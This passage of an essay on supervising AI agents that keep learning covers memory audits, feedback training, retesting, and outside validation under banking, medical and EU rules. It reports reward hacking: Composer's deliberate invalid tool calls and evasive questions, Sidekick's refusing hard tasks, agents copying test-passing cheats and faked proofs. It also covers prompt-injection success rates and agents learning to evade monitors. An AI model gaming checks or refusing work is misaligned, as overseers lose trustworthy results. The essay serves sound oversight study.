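Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent whose memory consists of ten logs that the system adds to but, in normal operation, never edits. The system works out what the agent currently knows by reading the entries in order, so an auditor can trace any fact to the step that created it. For example, Brady reconstructs 56 seconds of the agent's work from the logs alone, including six calls to a model and five uses of tools.

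The system ran on 19 days of a 23-day trial and made 24,035 entries in its main activity log. Its stored records took up 41.3 megabytes. At that rate, a year of daily work would take less than a gigabyte, so storage cost is not a good reason to go without logs. The trial shows little more than that the design can work, because it covered one system with one operator, Brady chose the examples, and nobody rigorously checked the agent's diagnoses of its own faults.

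In one of those examples, a tool let helper agents put questions into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed them. An auditor reading the log would have wrongly attributed those messages to a person. Brady replaced the tool after the main agent noticed odd turns in its conversations.

GitHub's Copilot agent checks each memory against the code before using it. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) gives the example of a memory recording that a version number must be the same in three places. The memory lists the exact lines of code that support it and the reason for keeping it. If the agent finds that those lines contradict the memory, its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version.

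GitHub tested this by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents caught the contradictions in every case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. In a randomized comparison with real users, developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's changes when it had memories and 83 percent when it didn't. This is good evidence that the memories are useful, but the merge rate doesn't measure how many of them are true.

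A citation to code helps only when the code reflects the fact. If the settlement service waits two days before releasing a refund, note 112 could cite the line of code that sets the wait, and that line would still be there in September. The bank's letter is the evidence that matters. For facts about the outside world, the company needs notes that cite documents, and somebody has to connect a new letter to the notes that cite the old one.

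Anthropic's dreaming feature, still a research preview, lets an employer inspect a rewrite of the agent's memory before using it. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It leaves the old store unchanged, and the employer can adopt or discard the new one. Anthropic also keeps a record of the dreaming session.

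The payments company could compare the two stores note by note, have insiders review the changes that affect money, and run its local test set with each store before switching. Insiders need to review these changes because dreaming resolves contradictions by keeping the latest value, which may be a colleague's mistaken remark. An agent may also have worked through far more than 100 sessions in six months, so the transcripts behind a March note may not be among those Claude reads. The company can give Claude instructions about the new store's format, and could use them to ask for the source of each note.

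### What a readable note doesn't reveal

An auditor who has verified all of an agent's notes still doesn't know how the agent will use them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories to see whether the agents' behavior changed, testing four memory systems, 13 models and nine kinds of task. Agents depended heavily on full records of past work, but often ignored or misread short lessons drawn from those records.

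In one experiment on web tasks, the agent had stored only short lessons. Deleting them lowered its success rate, but scrambling their key details, replacing them with irrelevant advice or filling the space with meaningless symbols made almost no difference. The agent seemed to benefit from having some text there, whatever it contained.

This is why the fifth step of the replay uses an unrelated note and a corrected one. If removing a note changes the agent's behavior but replacing it with an unrelated one doesn't, the note's content isn't the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to lessons too vague to guide anyone, so a note with an exact ledger code may influence the agent more than the lessons they tested.

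Agents can also fail to act on specific facts in their retrieved notes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 hard cases in which one memory system retrieved notes that included the correct, latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Correcting note 112 is therefore not enough, and the company should replay some of the 31 refunds with the corrected note before it lets the agent post refunds again.

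### When the learning is in the weights

If the company had instead trained the two-day rule into the model's weights, there would be no note 112 to read, date or delete. The auditor could still test the model by giving it refunds that the bank hasn't confirmed after two days and comparing its answers with those of earlier versions. But the auditor would only find rules that somebody thought to test for, whereas reading through 300 notes can turn up a rule that nobody at the company knew the agent was following.

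Interpretability research offers some help. Researchers can trace a behavior to particular components of a model by altering the activity inside it. This might show where the model handles refunds, but not that its refund rule came from an email in March or that the bank has since withdrawn the rule.

The closest equivalent to removing a note is retraining the model without the examples it learned the rule from. This costs far more than a replay and may change other behavior. Restoring the weights from before the training is easier but discards everything else the model has learned since. A company that trains on its own work should at least keep each version of the weights and the training examples, with their dates and sources. It would also be sensible to use notes for rules that outsiders can change, such as a bank's procedures, even if the company trains the model on everything else.

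### Privacy and shared notes

The notes may contain information about people that the company has no good reason to keep. A note about one shop's disputed refunds could include the owner's name and bank details, and another might record that a particular manager approves late changes without reading them. Employees should know before they confide in an agent that administrators may be able to read its notes. Copilot's notes on a user's preferences, for example, can include direct quotes, and administrators on business plans can view, export and delete them.

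Auditors want a complete history, but a customer may have the right to have personal data deleted. Anthropic's stores allow a compromise called redaction, which removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Deleting or redacting a note doesn't remove copies elsewhere. A customer's name may still appear in a session transcript, or in a store that dreaming produced from the original. Auditors can use the list of stores from the start of the audit to see where else to look.

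Shared notes also need an owner, because one mistake can reach every agent that reads them. GitHub lets Copilot create shared facts only from the activity of people who can change the code, and the codebase's owners can review and delete them later. Anthropic's stores can be made read-only for particular sessions, but agents can write to them by default. OpenAI's data agent offers to save a user's correction for everyone, which could spread a confident user's misunderstanding across the company.

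The payments company could let each agent write working notes freely but require approval before a note enters the shared store. The approver should be whoever is responsible for the rule the note describes, so finance would approve notes about ledger codes and the release manager those about timing. Approving a note should not grant a permission, since permissions belong in the access system. If the agent writes 50 notes a month and proposes ten for sharing, reviewing those ten for ten minutes each would take less than two hours a month.

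Suspending a note should be easier than adding one. An accountant who suspects note 112 is wrong should be able to switch it off for every agent that afternoon. The accountant should also be able to make the agents ask before moving any refund out of 4417 until finance decides what the note should say.

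## Supervising an agent that keeps learning from workplace feedback

An audit describes the agent's notes as they stood on one day. While finance is still deciding what note 112 should say, the agent keeps posting refunds, colleagues keep approving, editing and complaining about its work, and it keeps learning from their reactions. A supervisor therefore has to oversee how the agent learns, including what it learns from these reactions.

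### How reactions become a training signal

An agent with a memory store can turn a complaint into a note within minutes. A company that trains the agent's weights instead must first convert people's reactions into examples or scores. Suppose an accountant changes 4410 to 4417 in a posting the agent proposed. The corrected posting can serve as an answer to imitate, as the better of two answers, or as a reason to give the original a low score. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares these kinds of learning methods and finds that none is always best, though a simple combination worked best in the two domains tested.

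Approvals and silence are harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that reactions such as clicks, copies and skips never definitely show that an answer was bad, since a person who does nothing may be satisfied or may not have looked. Some answers are also more likely than others to get a reaction. At the payments company, a shop owner may complain about a late refund within an hour, while a wrong ledger code draws no complaint until the end of the month.

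An agent that learns from workplace feedback can learn to exploit weak checks. Suppose careful posting is right 98 percent of the time, but shops complain about the wait in 15 percent of cases. Quick posting involves no wait but is right only 80 percent of the time. If reviewers catch 55 percent of wrong postings, quick posting draws a bad reaction in 11 percent of cases (0.20 × 0.55) and careful posting in about 16 percent (0.15 + 0.02 × 0.55). Training on those reactions would teach the agent to post quickly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Careful posting would score better only if reviewers caught more than about 83 percent of wrong postings.

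In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in a simulated customer service agent that learned only through memory. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

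In another test, seven models received histories of past feedback for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the customer or the company. They did so in about 72 percent of cases on average, and never when they had no memory. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the figure to 51 percent. The histories were artificial, so these percentages don't predict how often the problem would arise in an office, but the comparison between models with and without memory is good evidence that the remembered feedback caused it.

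Feedback can also make a bad memory worse. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents start with a memory that mixes sound and misleading entries, and a simulated user criticizes safe but costly behavior and praises risky shortcuts. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 took the risky course 73.5 percent of the time in the first round and 94.0 percent in the third. Without the feedback, the rate rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Few real users would be so consistently wrong, but a busy department that thanks the agent for speed and complains about its questions would push it in the same direction.

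### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights so that actions with high scores become more likely. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from customers' sessions with the current version, converts the customers' responses into scores, and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

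The speed matters because the scores are noisy and are most useful for training the version that produced the work. If Cursor trained on reactions to much older versions, it would be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, customers kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often. Response delay fell by 10.3 percent. The improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't report margins of error or how many customers took part.

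Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as garbled requests to read a file, on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The second kind was harder to recognize. Part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the scoring discouraged asking, so the editing rate would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the scoring until the rate stabilized.

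Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for software that customers run straight away, but less so for a wrong ledger code, which people may not notice as quickly.

Composer also learns from many customers at once. One company's rule about code 4417 would have almost no effect on its training, so the model probably gains mostly general skill. Cursor says it is exploring versions tailored to particular organizations.

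### Weights trained for one company

Some companies have already trained models on their own work, but in batches rather than continuously. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens of internal material. One type of training example combines a piece of code, a reviewer's comment on it, and the code after its author responded to the comment. Another consists of the edits a developer made between a failed build and the next successful one.

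In a blind trial with 29,000 Google developers, the customized model needed 23 percent fewer iterations than ordinary Gemini, and about 17 percent more of its code survived. Kini and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary model that could search the same internal material, so the trial doesn't show whether retraining was better than supplying documents. Training on review comments has a drawback for an overseer because the model learns what reviewers object to but not what they overlook.

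Meta had a smaller gain. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that developers accepted 16.13 percent of the patches from a model trained on Meta's code and 13 percent of those from GPT-4o.

*Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that a large technology company trained for more than 100,000 of its developers and retrains in scheduled cycles. In one experiment, the researchers trained it further on 4,572 examples of restructuring code, and its score on a restructuring test rose by 18 points. At building new projects from scratch, it did better in two agent programs and worse in two others. A retest should therefore include work that the new training wasn't meant to affect.

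Experts at the delivery company DoorDash disagreed about how to structure a messy restaurant menu but agreed more easily on whether a finished one was right. According to *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026), by Applied Compute, the vendor that did the work, the two companies built an automatic grader that matched the experts' verdicts and used it to train a model. In a live comparison, the share of low-quality menus fell by roughly 30 percent.

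A company's own grader can have loopholes too. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, used AI graders to train the model behind its assistant, Sidekick. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. When asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for customers with the tag "enabled" rather than checking the account status field. As with a wrong ledger code, only somebody who knows the system would notice the mistake. Shopify updated both its automatic checks and its AI graders to recognize such answers, which raised the accuracy of the automatic checks from about 93 to 99 percent.

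None of these accounts describes a company continually updating a model's weights from its own employees' daily reactions. DoorDash comes closest, but when Applied Compute wrote about it, feeding corrections from live work back into training was still a next step.

### An audit of agents that learn banking

In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (August 2026), Li and Zhu tested whether learning from harmless work could make an agent less safe. Their agents worked in a simulated online bank, with tools for reading transactions, sending transfers and changing scheduled payments. Before running any agent, the researchers examined the benchmark's 16 automatic checks and found four faulty. One accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong recipient. They repaired three and dropped the task that depended on the fourth.

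An agent running on Qwen 3.7 Flash carried out 22 ordinary tasks, and three learning systems then received identical records of that work. SkillOpt revises a document of written skills and adopts a revision only if it passes a validation test. Agent Workflow Memory extracts procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank writes short lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task. Li and Zhu repeated the process three times and withheld the test tasks until the learning was over. In some tests, the text that the bank's tools returned contained an attacker's instructions.

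| Agent | Ordinary tasks correct | Attacks where it read the hostile text | Attack success after reading | Attack success overall | Attacked runs with unauthorized account changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 74.1% | 82.0% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 80.2% | 59.1% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, original format | 31.9% | 29.9% | 65.3% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
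| Agent Workflow Memory, adapted format | 75.6% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 71.4% |

SkillOpt made the agent better at its job and somewhat less likely to obey hostile text once it had read it. But it also taught the agent to look through more transactions and files before acting, and attackers had put their instructions in such records. The chance that the agent read the hostile text rose from 82.0 to 94.3 percent, while the chance that it obeyed the text after reading it fell from 60.5 to 56.2 percent. Overall attack success, the product of the two, therefore rose from 49.6 to 53.0 percent. The agent read hostile text more often in all three repetitions, but overall attack success rose in only two.

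ReasoningBank improved the agent's ordinary work even more without increasing attack success, so learning doesn't have to make an agent easier to attack. However, the agent answered correctly in only 64.7 percent of cases when it had retrieved lessons from past failures, compared with 93.1 percent when the lessons came from past successes. All ten cases that it got wrong both before and after learning involved lessons from past failures. Li and Zhu caution that the lessons may not have caused these errors, since difficult tasks may resemble earlier difficult tasks.

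Agent Workflow Memory at first seemed to make the agent useless but unusually safe. Its procedures were formatted for agents that write their actions as text, but this agent had to call tools directly. In 380 of 540 runs, the agent wrote actions as text and called no tools, so it rarely read anything hostile. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting tags without changing the procedures, ordinary performance recovered and attack success almost tripled. If the payments agent's monthly security test suddenly improves, somebody should check that the agent is still doing its work.

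The audit covers one model, one simulated bank and a single round of learning, and the agents had no defenses against the attacks. Li and Zhu claim no statistical significance, and they added the adapted format only after seeing the first results. The measurements would still be useful elsewhere, because a company that records how much its agent reads and does, as well as how often it succeeds, could notice behavior like SkillOpt's extra reading or the 380 idle runs.

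### When one agent's cheating reaches the others

An agent can also learn from what the company accepts from other agents. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing special code to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

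When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which the system marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but didn't stop them. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Even if a reviewer at the payments company blocks a bad patch, other agents who can still read it may copy it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

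Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one). The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39 percent compared with 32). This is mildly reassuring about memory stores, though each set of notes came from one agent's work on a single problem.

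The results also varied by model and setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. In large networks where one planted agent cheated and nothing was marked as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 cheated on the second. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

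Agents have also spread a cheat that nobody planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs. One agent discovered it could redefine a theorem's symbols and turn an unproved conjecture into something trivially true without the checker detecting the change. It saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones.

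Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against overestimating how strongly such behavior spreads. In one incident it reviews, agents probably found the message board containing the cheats only because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

### Whether goals change along with skills

An agent that posts refunds quickly because speed earns approval has picked up a bad habit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning on the job could also change an agent's goals, and proposes three ways this could happen.

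The first is that the developer loses control over what the training rewards. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that encourage bad behavior. After release, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards, much as people paid by the billable hour may become less honest about their time. Researchers have observed parts of this route. Besides the refund experiment, Shao and colleagues found that several models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, and one computer-using agent lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions. Composer's broken tool calls also came from live rewards. Habits that earned rewards could explain all these changes in behavior without any change in goals.

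In the second route, called value systematization, an agent reflects on its goals and replaces several of them with a simpler, broader one. Conflicts between goals could start the process. For example, if the payments agent repeatedly has to choose between speed and accuracy, it might decide that speed always comes first, save that conclusion, and apply it to questions its employer never considered. The argument for this route relies on analogies with how people come to adopt a philosophy such as utilitarianism. The essay offers no observed case in a deployed agent and acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect in this way.

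The third is memetic spread, in which one agent passes goals or values to others through shared notes or weight updates. Vaid and the DeepMind case show that a method of cheating can spread between agents, but not that the agents adopted a lasting goal. An agent can copy a trick simply because it works. The essay also mentions chatbot personas that persuaded users to copy text that would recreate the personas in other chats, but people did the copying in that case.

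The chance that the agent's goals will change affects which safeguards are worth keeping. The essay considers all three routes more dangerous when the learning is unlimited and unreadable, which is another reason to store what the agent learns in notes rather than weights. It also warns that an agent that learns from its monitor's scores is in effect training to evade the monitor, and suggests that the agent shouldn't learn from work the monitor rejects. But Cursor's Composer exploited the fact that certain failures didn't count, which complicates this advice. One compromise would be to train the agent on ordinary mistakes, such as a rejected ledger code, while keeping a separate safety monitor's verdicts from it.

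### Versions, triggers and comparisons

Each time the agent learns something lasting, the company should be able to identify exactly what changed. The company needs a version number that covers the weights, memory store, context files, software, permissions and, if it trains the model, the scoring rules. Every posting should carry that number. If the agent wrongly posts 31 refunds, the company can then see which version posted them and what else that version did.

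A weekly test can miss a sudden change like the one at round 60, so certain events should also trigger a retest.

| Event | What to test first |
|---|---|
| A new or changed note about money, permissions or customer data | Tasks that depend on the rule |
| A new model, agent software or way of selecting notes | The full local test set |
| A change in how the company scores the agent's work | Difficult tasks, and tasks where it should ask first |
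| A procedure change at the partner bank | Old and new versions of the rule |
| An accepted posting that turns out to be wrong or dishonest | Similar tasks, for every agent that could have seen it |
| A sharp change in how often the agent asks, declines, edits, reads files or calls tools | A sample of recent work, then the security tests |

The trigger in the last row would have caught Composer's unnecessary questions and the idle banking agent. Forecasts of how the agent will change could become another trigger if researchers can make them reliable.

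The retest should compare the new version with the last one the company approved, because comparing it only with the previous version can hide a slow decline. If each weekly version is one point worse than the one before, no single comparison will look alarming, but after ten weeks the agent will have lost ten points. A company can also approve a series of slightly worse versions, so it should compare the agent with the first approved version a few times a year.

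An average score can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. SkillOpt got 23 banking cases right that the original agent had got wrong, but got ten wrong that the original had got right. The payments company should reject a new version that improves on help texts but gets worse on permissions. However, repeated runs of the original banking agent gave different results in 10 of 135 comparisons, so the company should rerun any newly failed task before concluding that learning caused the failure.

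### Releasing to a few users and rolling back

A version that passes the tests still shouldn't go to everyone at once. DoorDash checked its model with an automatic grader, then human graders, then a live comparison on a large sample of menus, before using it for all menus in the United States. Internal testers should also use the new version. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that matching scores on existing benchmarks and clean results from a live trial weren't enough to show that a model was ready. Internal testers had found it inserting code in the wrong place.

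A small company may have too little work for a small trial to be informative. With 1,000 refunds a month, giving the new version 5 percent of them for a week would cover about 12. If the new version gets one refund in 20 wrong, it has a 54 percent chance of getting all 12 right (0.95¹²). The company could instead have the new version propose a posting for all of that week's 230 or so refunds while the approved version processes them. Insiders would then need to examine only the cases where the two versions' postings differ, plus a few where they match. Like any test copy, the new version should keep its notes out of the main memory store.

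If something goes wrong, the company should first pause learning and then restore the last approved version. It needs to practice this. Every few months, somebody can restore an old version in a sandbox, run 20 tasks, and check that the results match the originals and that the restoration was quick enough. Restoring old weights won't remove bad notes, and restoring both the weights and the notes won't move the 31 refunds back to 4417. The old version may also lack legitimate changes made since. If the company returns to August's version, it has to add the bank's September procedure again before the agent posts anything.

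### Retesting weekly or after every change

Suppose a full retest costs 800 euros, based on 200 tasks at 2 euros each in computing and five hours of insiders' time at 80 euros an hour. Testing weekly would cost about 3,500 euros a month. Testing after every lasting change would cost 40,000 euros a month if the agent makes 50 such changes. A company that updated its agent every five hours and retested it each time would need 144 tests a month, costing about 115,000 euros.

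Testing before each change takes effect prevents the losses that build up while a bad change waits for the weekly test, 3.5 days on average. Suppose one change a month is harmful and the test catches 80 percent of harmful changes. If *L* is the daily loss from a harmful change, testing every change is worth the extra cost when

0.8 × 3.5 × *L* > 40,000 − 3,500

so *L* has to exceed about 13,000 euros a day. For most mistakes in refund codes, that seems too high.

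A short check of the changes most likely to do harm makes more sense. If ten changes a month affect money or permissions, and checking each one on 30 relevant tasks costs 120 euros, the checks cost 1,200 euros a month on top of the weekly tests. If they catch half of the harmful changes that the weekly test would have found later, they pay for themselves when *L* exceeds about 860 euros a day (1,200 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 3.5)).

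Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each full test has a 5 percent chance of failing a harmless version, 50 tests a month would produce two or three false alarms, while weekly tests would produce about one every five months. People who keep investigating harmless versions may stop taking failures seriously.

The time and cost of a full retest depend heavily on how large the test tasks are. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran an agent on five long restructuring jobs, which took nearly 99 hours and cost 1,500 dollars in total. At 300 dollars a job, 200 tasks of that size would cost 60,000 dollars. A company whose agent does such work would have to rely on short checks and close monitoring, and save the full retest for a new model or a serious incident.

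## Letting outsiders check a test they cannot run themselves

The payments company's own staff choose the tasks for every retest, write the answers, run the agent and mark the results. The company may already have told its partner bank or its insurer that the agent works. It can report a score that is too high without lying. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 78 percent and staff test it on five different sets of 60 tasks. The best of the five results will be about six points too high on average, and a manager could report it in good faith after deciding that the other four sets were badly written. Staff can also discard hard tasks as faulty, or put off a retest until a bad month is over.

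An outsider can't repeat the test without the tasks, the answers and the agent's notes, but can still check part of it.

### What an outsider can check, and at what cost

An outsider can set the method and leave insiders to run the test. An auditor from the partner bank, for example, might ask for 200 of September's refunds, chosen at random. The company first sends the auditor hashes of the full September list and of the agent's files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. After receiving the hashes, the auditor picks the random numbers that select the refunds. The company therefore can't choose a flattering sample, and most of the customer data stays with the company.

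Staff could still mark failures as passes, so the auditor has to inspect some of the marked tasks. If staff have changed 10 marks out of 200, inspecting 20 tasks at random will catch at least one changed mark about 66 percent of the time, and inspecting 50 will catch one about 95 percent of the time. That assumes the auditor can recognize a wrong posting. The partner bank is well placed to do so because it has its own record of which refunds it has confirmed, but most outsiders have nothing to compare the answers with.

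An outsider can also work on site under a confidentiality agreement, reading the notes, watching the test and asking the finance team why 4417 is right. Or the company can have employees who neither built the agent nor depend on its success write sealed tasks. The least intrusive option is to audit only the process, for example by checking that each task has a date and a named author, that staff ran the test before the release, and that someone acted on any failure.

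The table assumes that an outsider costs 150 euros an hour and an insider 80, plus 2 euros of computing per task.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What the outsider takes on trust | Outsider's and insiders' hours | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sets the method and inspects 20 of 200 tasks | Selective sampling and some false marks | Most of the answers | 30 and 15 | 6,100 |
| Outsider works on site for three weeks | Wrong answers, bad notes, pressure on staff | Whatever insiders can't or won't explain | 120 and 40 | 21,200 |
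| Independent staff write and run 60 sealed tasks | Failures that the agent's own team would miss | The staff's independence | 0 and 32 | 2,700 |
| Outsider audits the process | Missing tests and ignored failures | Every answer and every mark | 16 and 8 | 3,000 |

A process audit is cheap, but a test can pass one even if every answer in it is wrong. An audit is more useful alongside sealed tasks, because the auditor can check whether the task writers were independent, which is the only thing outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust.

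### Testing again at each hospital

Hospitals faced a similar problem with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold the model and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

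In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Part of the difference from Epic's figures may come from how each side defined sepsis and when it began. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before relying on it. That may be fair, but it implies that the developer's figure doesn't hold at a new hospital without further work.

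Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a test at one or two other hospitals can't establish that a model is reliable everywhere, because patients, equipment and clinical habits differ between hospitals and change over time. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards.

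Under the proposal, the people who have the answers do the checking, but not every hospital does this. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) found that 65 percent of the US hospitals they studied used predictive models, and that 61 percent of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. Local validation also guards against bias from the developer's interests better than bias from the user's. The Michigan researchers had patient records and no sepsis model to sell. The payments company also has its own records, but it has spent six months building its work around the agent and may not want to learn that the agent fails.

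US medical regulators can also approve a changing product without reviewing every change. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include changes that differ from one hospital to another.

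In March, nobody at the payments company could have listed the procedure that the partner bank introduced in September. But a plan written in March could have allowed the agent to revise notes about bank procedures if the new note cited a document from the bank and the agent then passed 30 refund tasks. The plan could also have barred the agent from ever changing its own approval limits. An outsider who knew little about refunds could check whether the company followed such a plan.

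### Validators inside banks

Banks rely on models to price loans and estimate losses, and outsiders can't easily judge those models either. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check their models. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, understand the model and can get it changed. The guidance says a model should generally be validated by people who didn't build it, don't use it and have no stake in whether it passes.

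A validator checks whether the model's design makes sense, monitors whether it still works as conditions change, and compares its forecasts with what happened. The bank reviews each model at least once a year. Its internal auditors then check that the validators did their work, without repeating it, and government examiners can inspect the records. A bank must also validate its own use of a model it buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. The guidance then recommends relying more on tests of how the model's outputs respond to different inputs, and on the bank's own results.

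At the payments company, a validator might be an accountant from another department who reports to the head of risk. The accountant would know the ledger well enough to write sealed tasks, and the head of risk's bonus shouldn't depend on how many refunds the agent handles. A firm of 60 people may have nobody who fits that description, in which case the company could borrow a validator from the partner bank.

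Even a formally independent validator has little power to challenge a release they can't delay. In 2012, JPMorgan's own model reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved a trading unit's reported risk, and the unit went on to lose more than 6 billion dollars. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look half as volatile as it was. According to JPMorgan's 2013 task force report on the losses, the reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly and may have been readier to overlook flaws as a result.

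In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that ties the amount of checking more closely to a model's risk. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. So bank validation is a precedent for overseeing an agent like the one at the payments company, but current US model risk guidance doesn't cover how to validate one.

### What the EU AI Act requires when a system keeps learning

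The EU AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent on a rented model for its own use can be both. The duties described here apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, evaluate employees or judge whether a consumer should get credit. The payments company's agent probably isn't high-risk if it only posts refunds, but it could become so if a manager also asked it to rate the support team's performance.

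Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act explicitly says that changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is similar to the American approach to medical devices.

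Providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. This could happen if the payments agent treated its own past postings as evidence of the right ledger code.

The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employee who never learned the refund rules and approves whatever the agent proposes about refunds wouldn't meet that standard.

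The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer must monitor the system, report risks to the provider and keep the logs for at least six months. Six months can be too short for an agent with a long memory. Note 112 came from a session on March 9. If the payments agent were high-risk, the company could lawfully delete that session's log on September 9, twelve days before finance found the 31 wrong postings.

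Two features of the Act limit how much it helps outsiders. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Authorities can demand the documentation and logs, but they would have the usual difficulty interpreting them. The Act also gives a deployer the provider's responsibilities if the deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it leaves unclear whether months of ordinary use can count as such a modification when nobody decided to change anything.

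Companies have some time to work this out, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether rules can cover a model that changes

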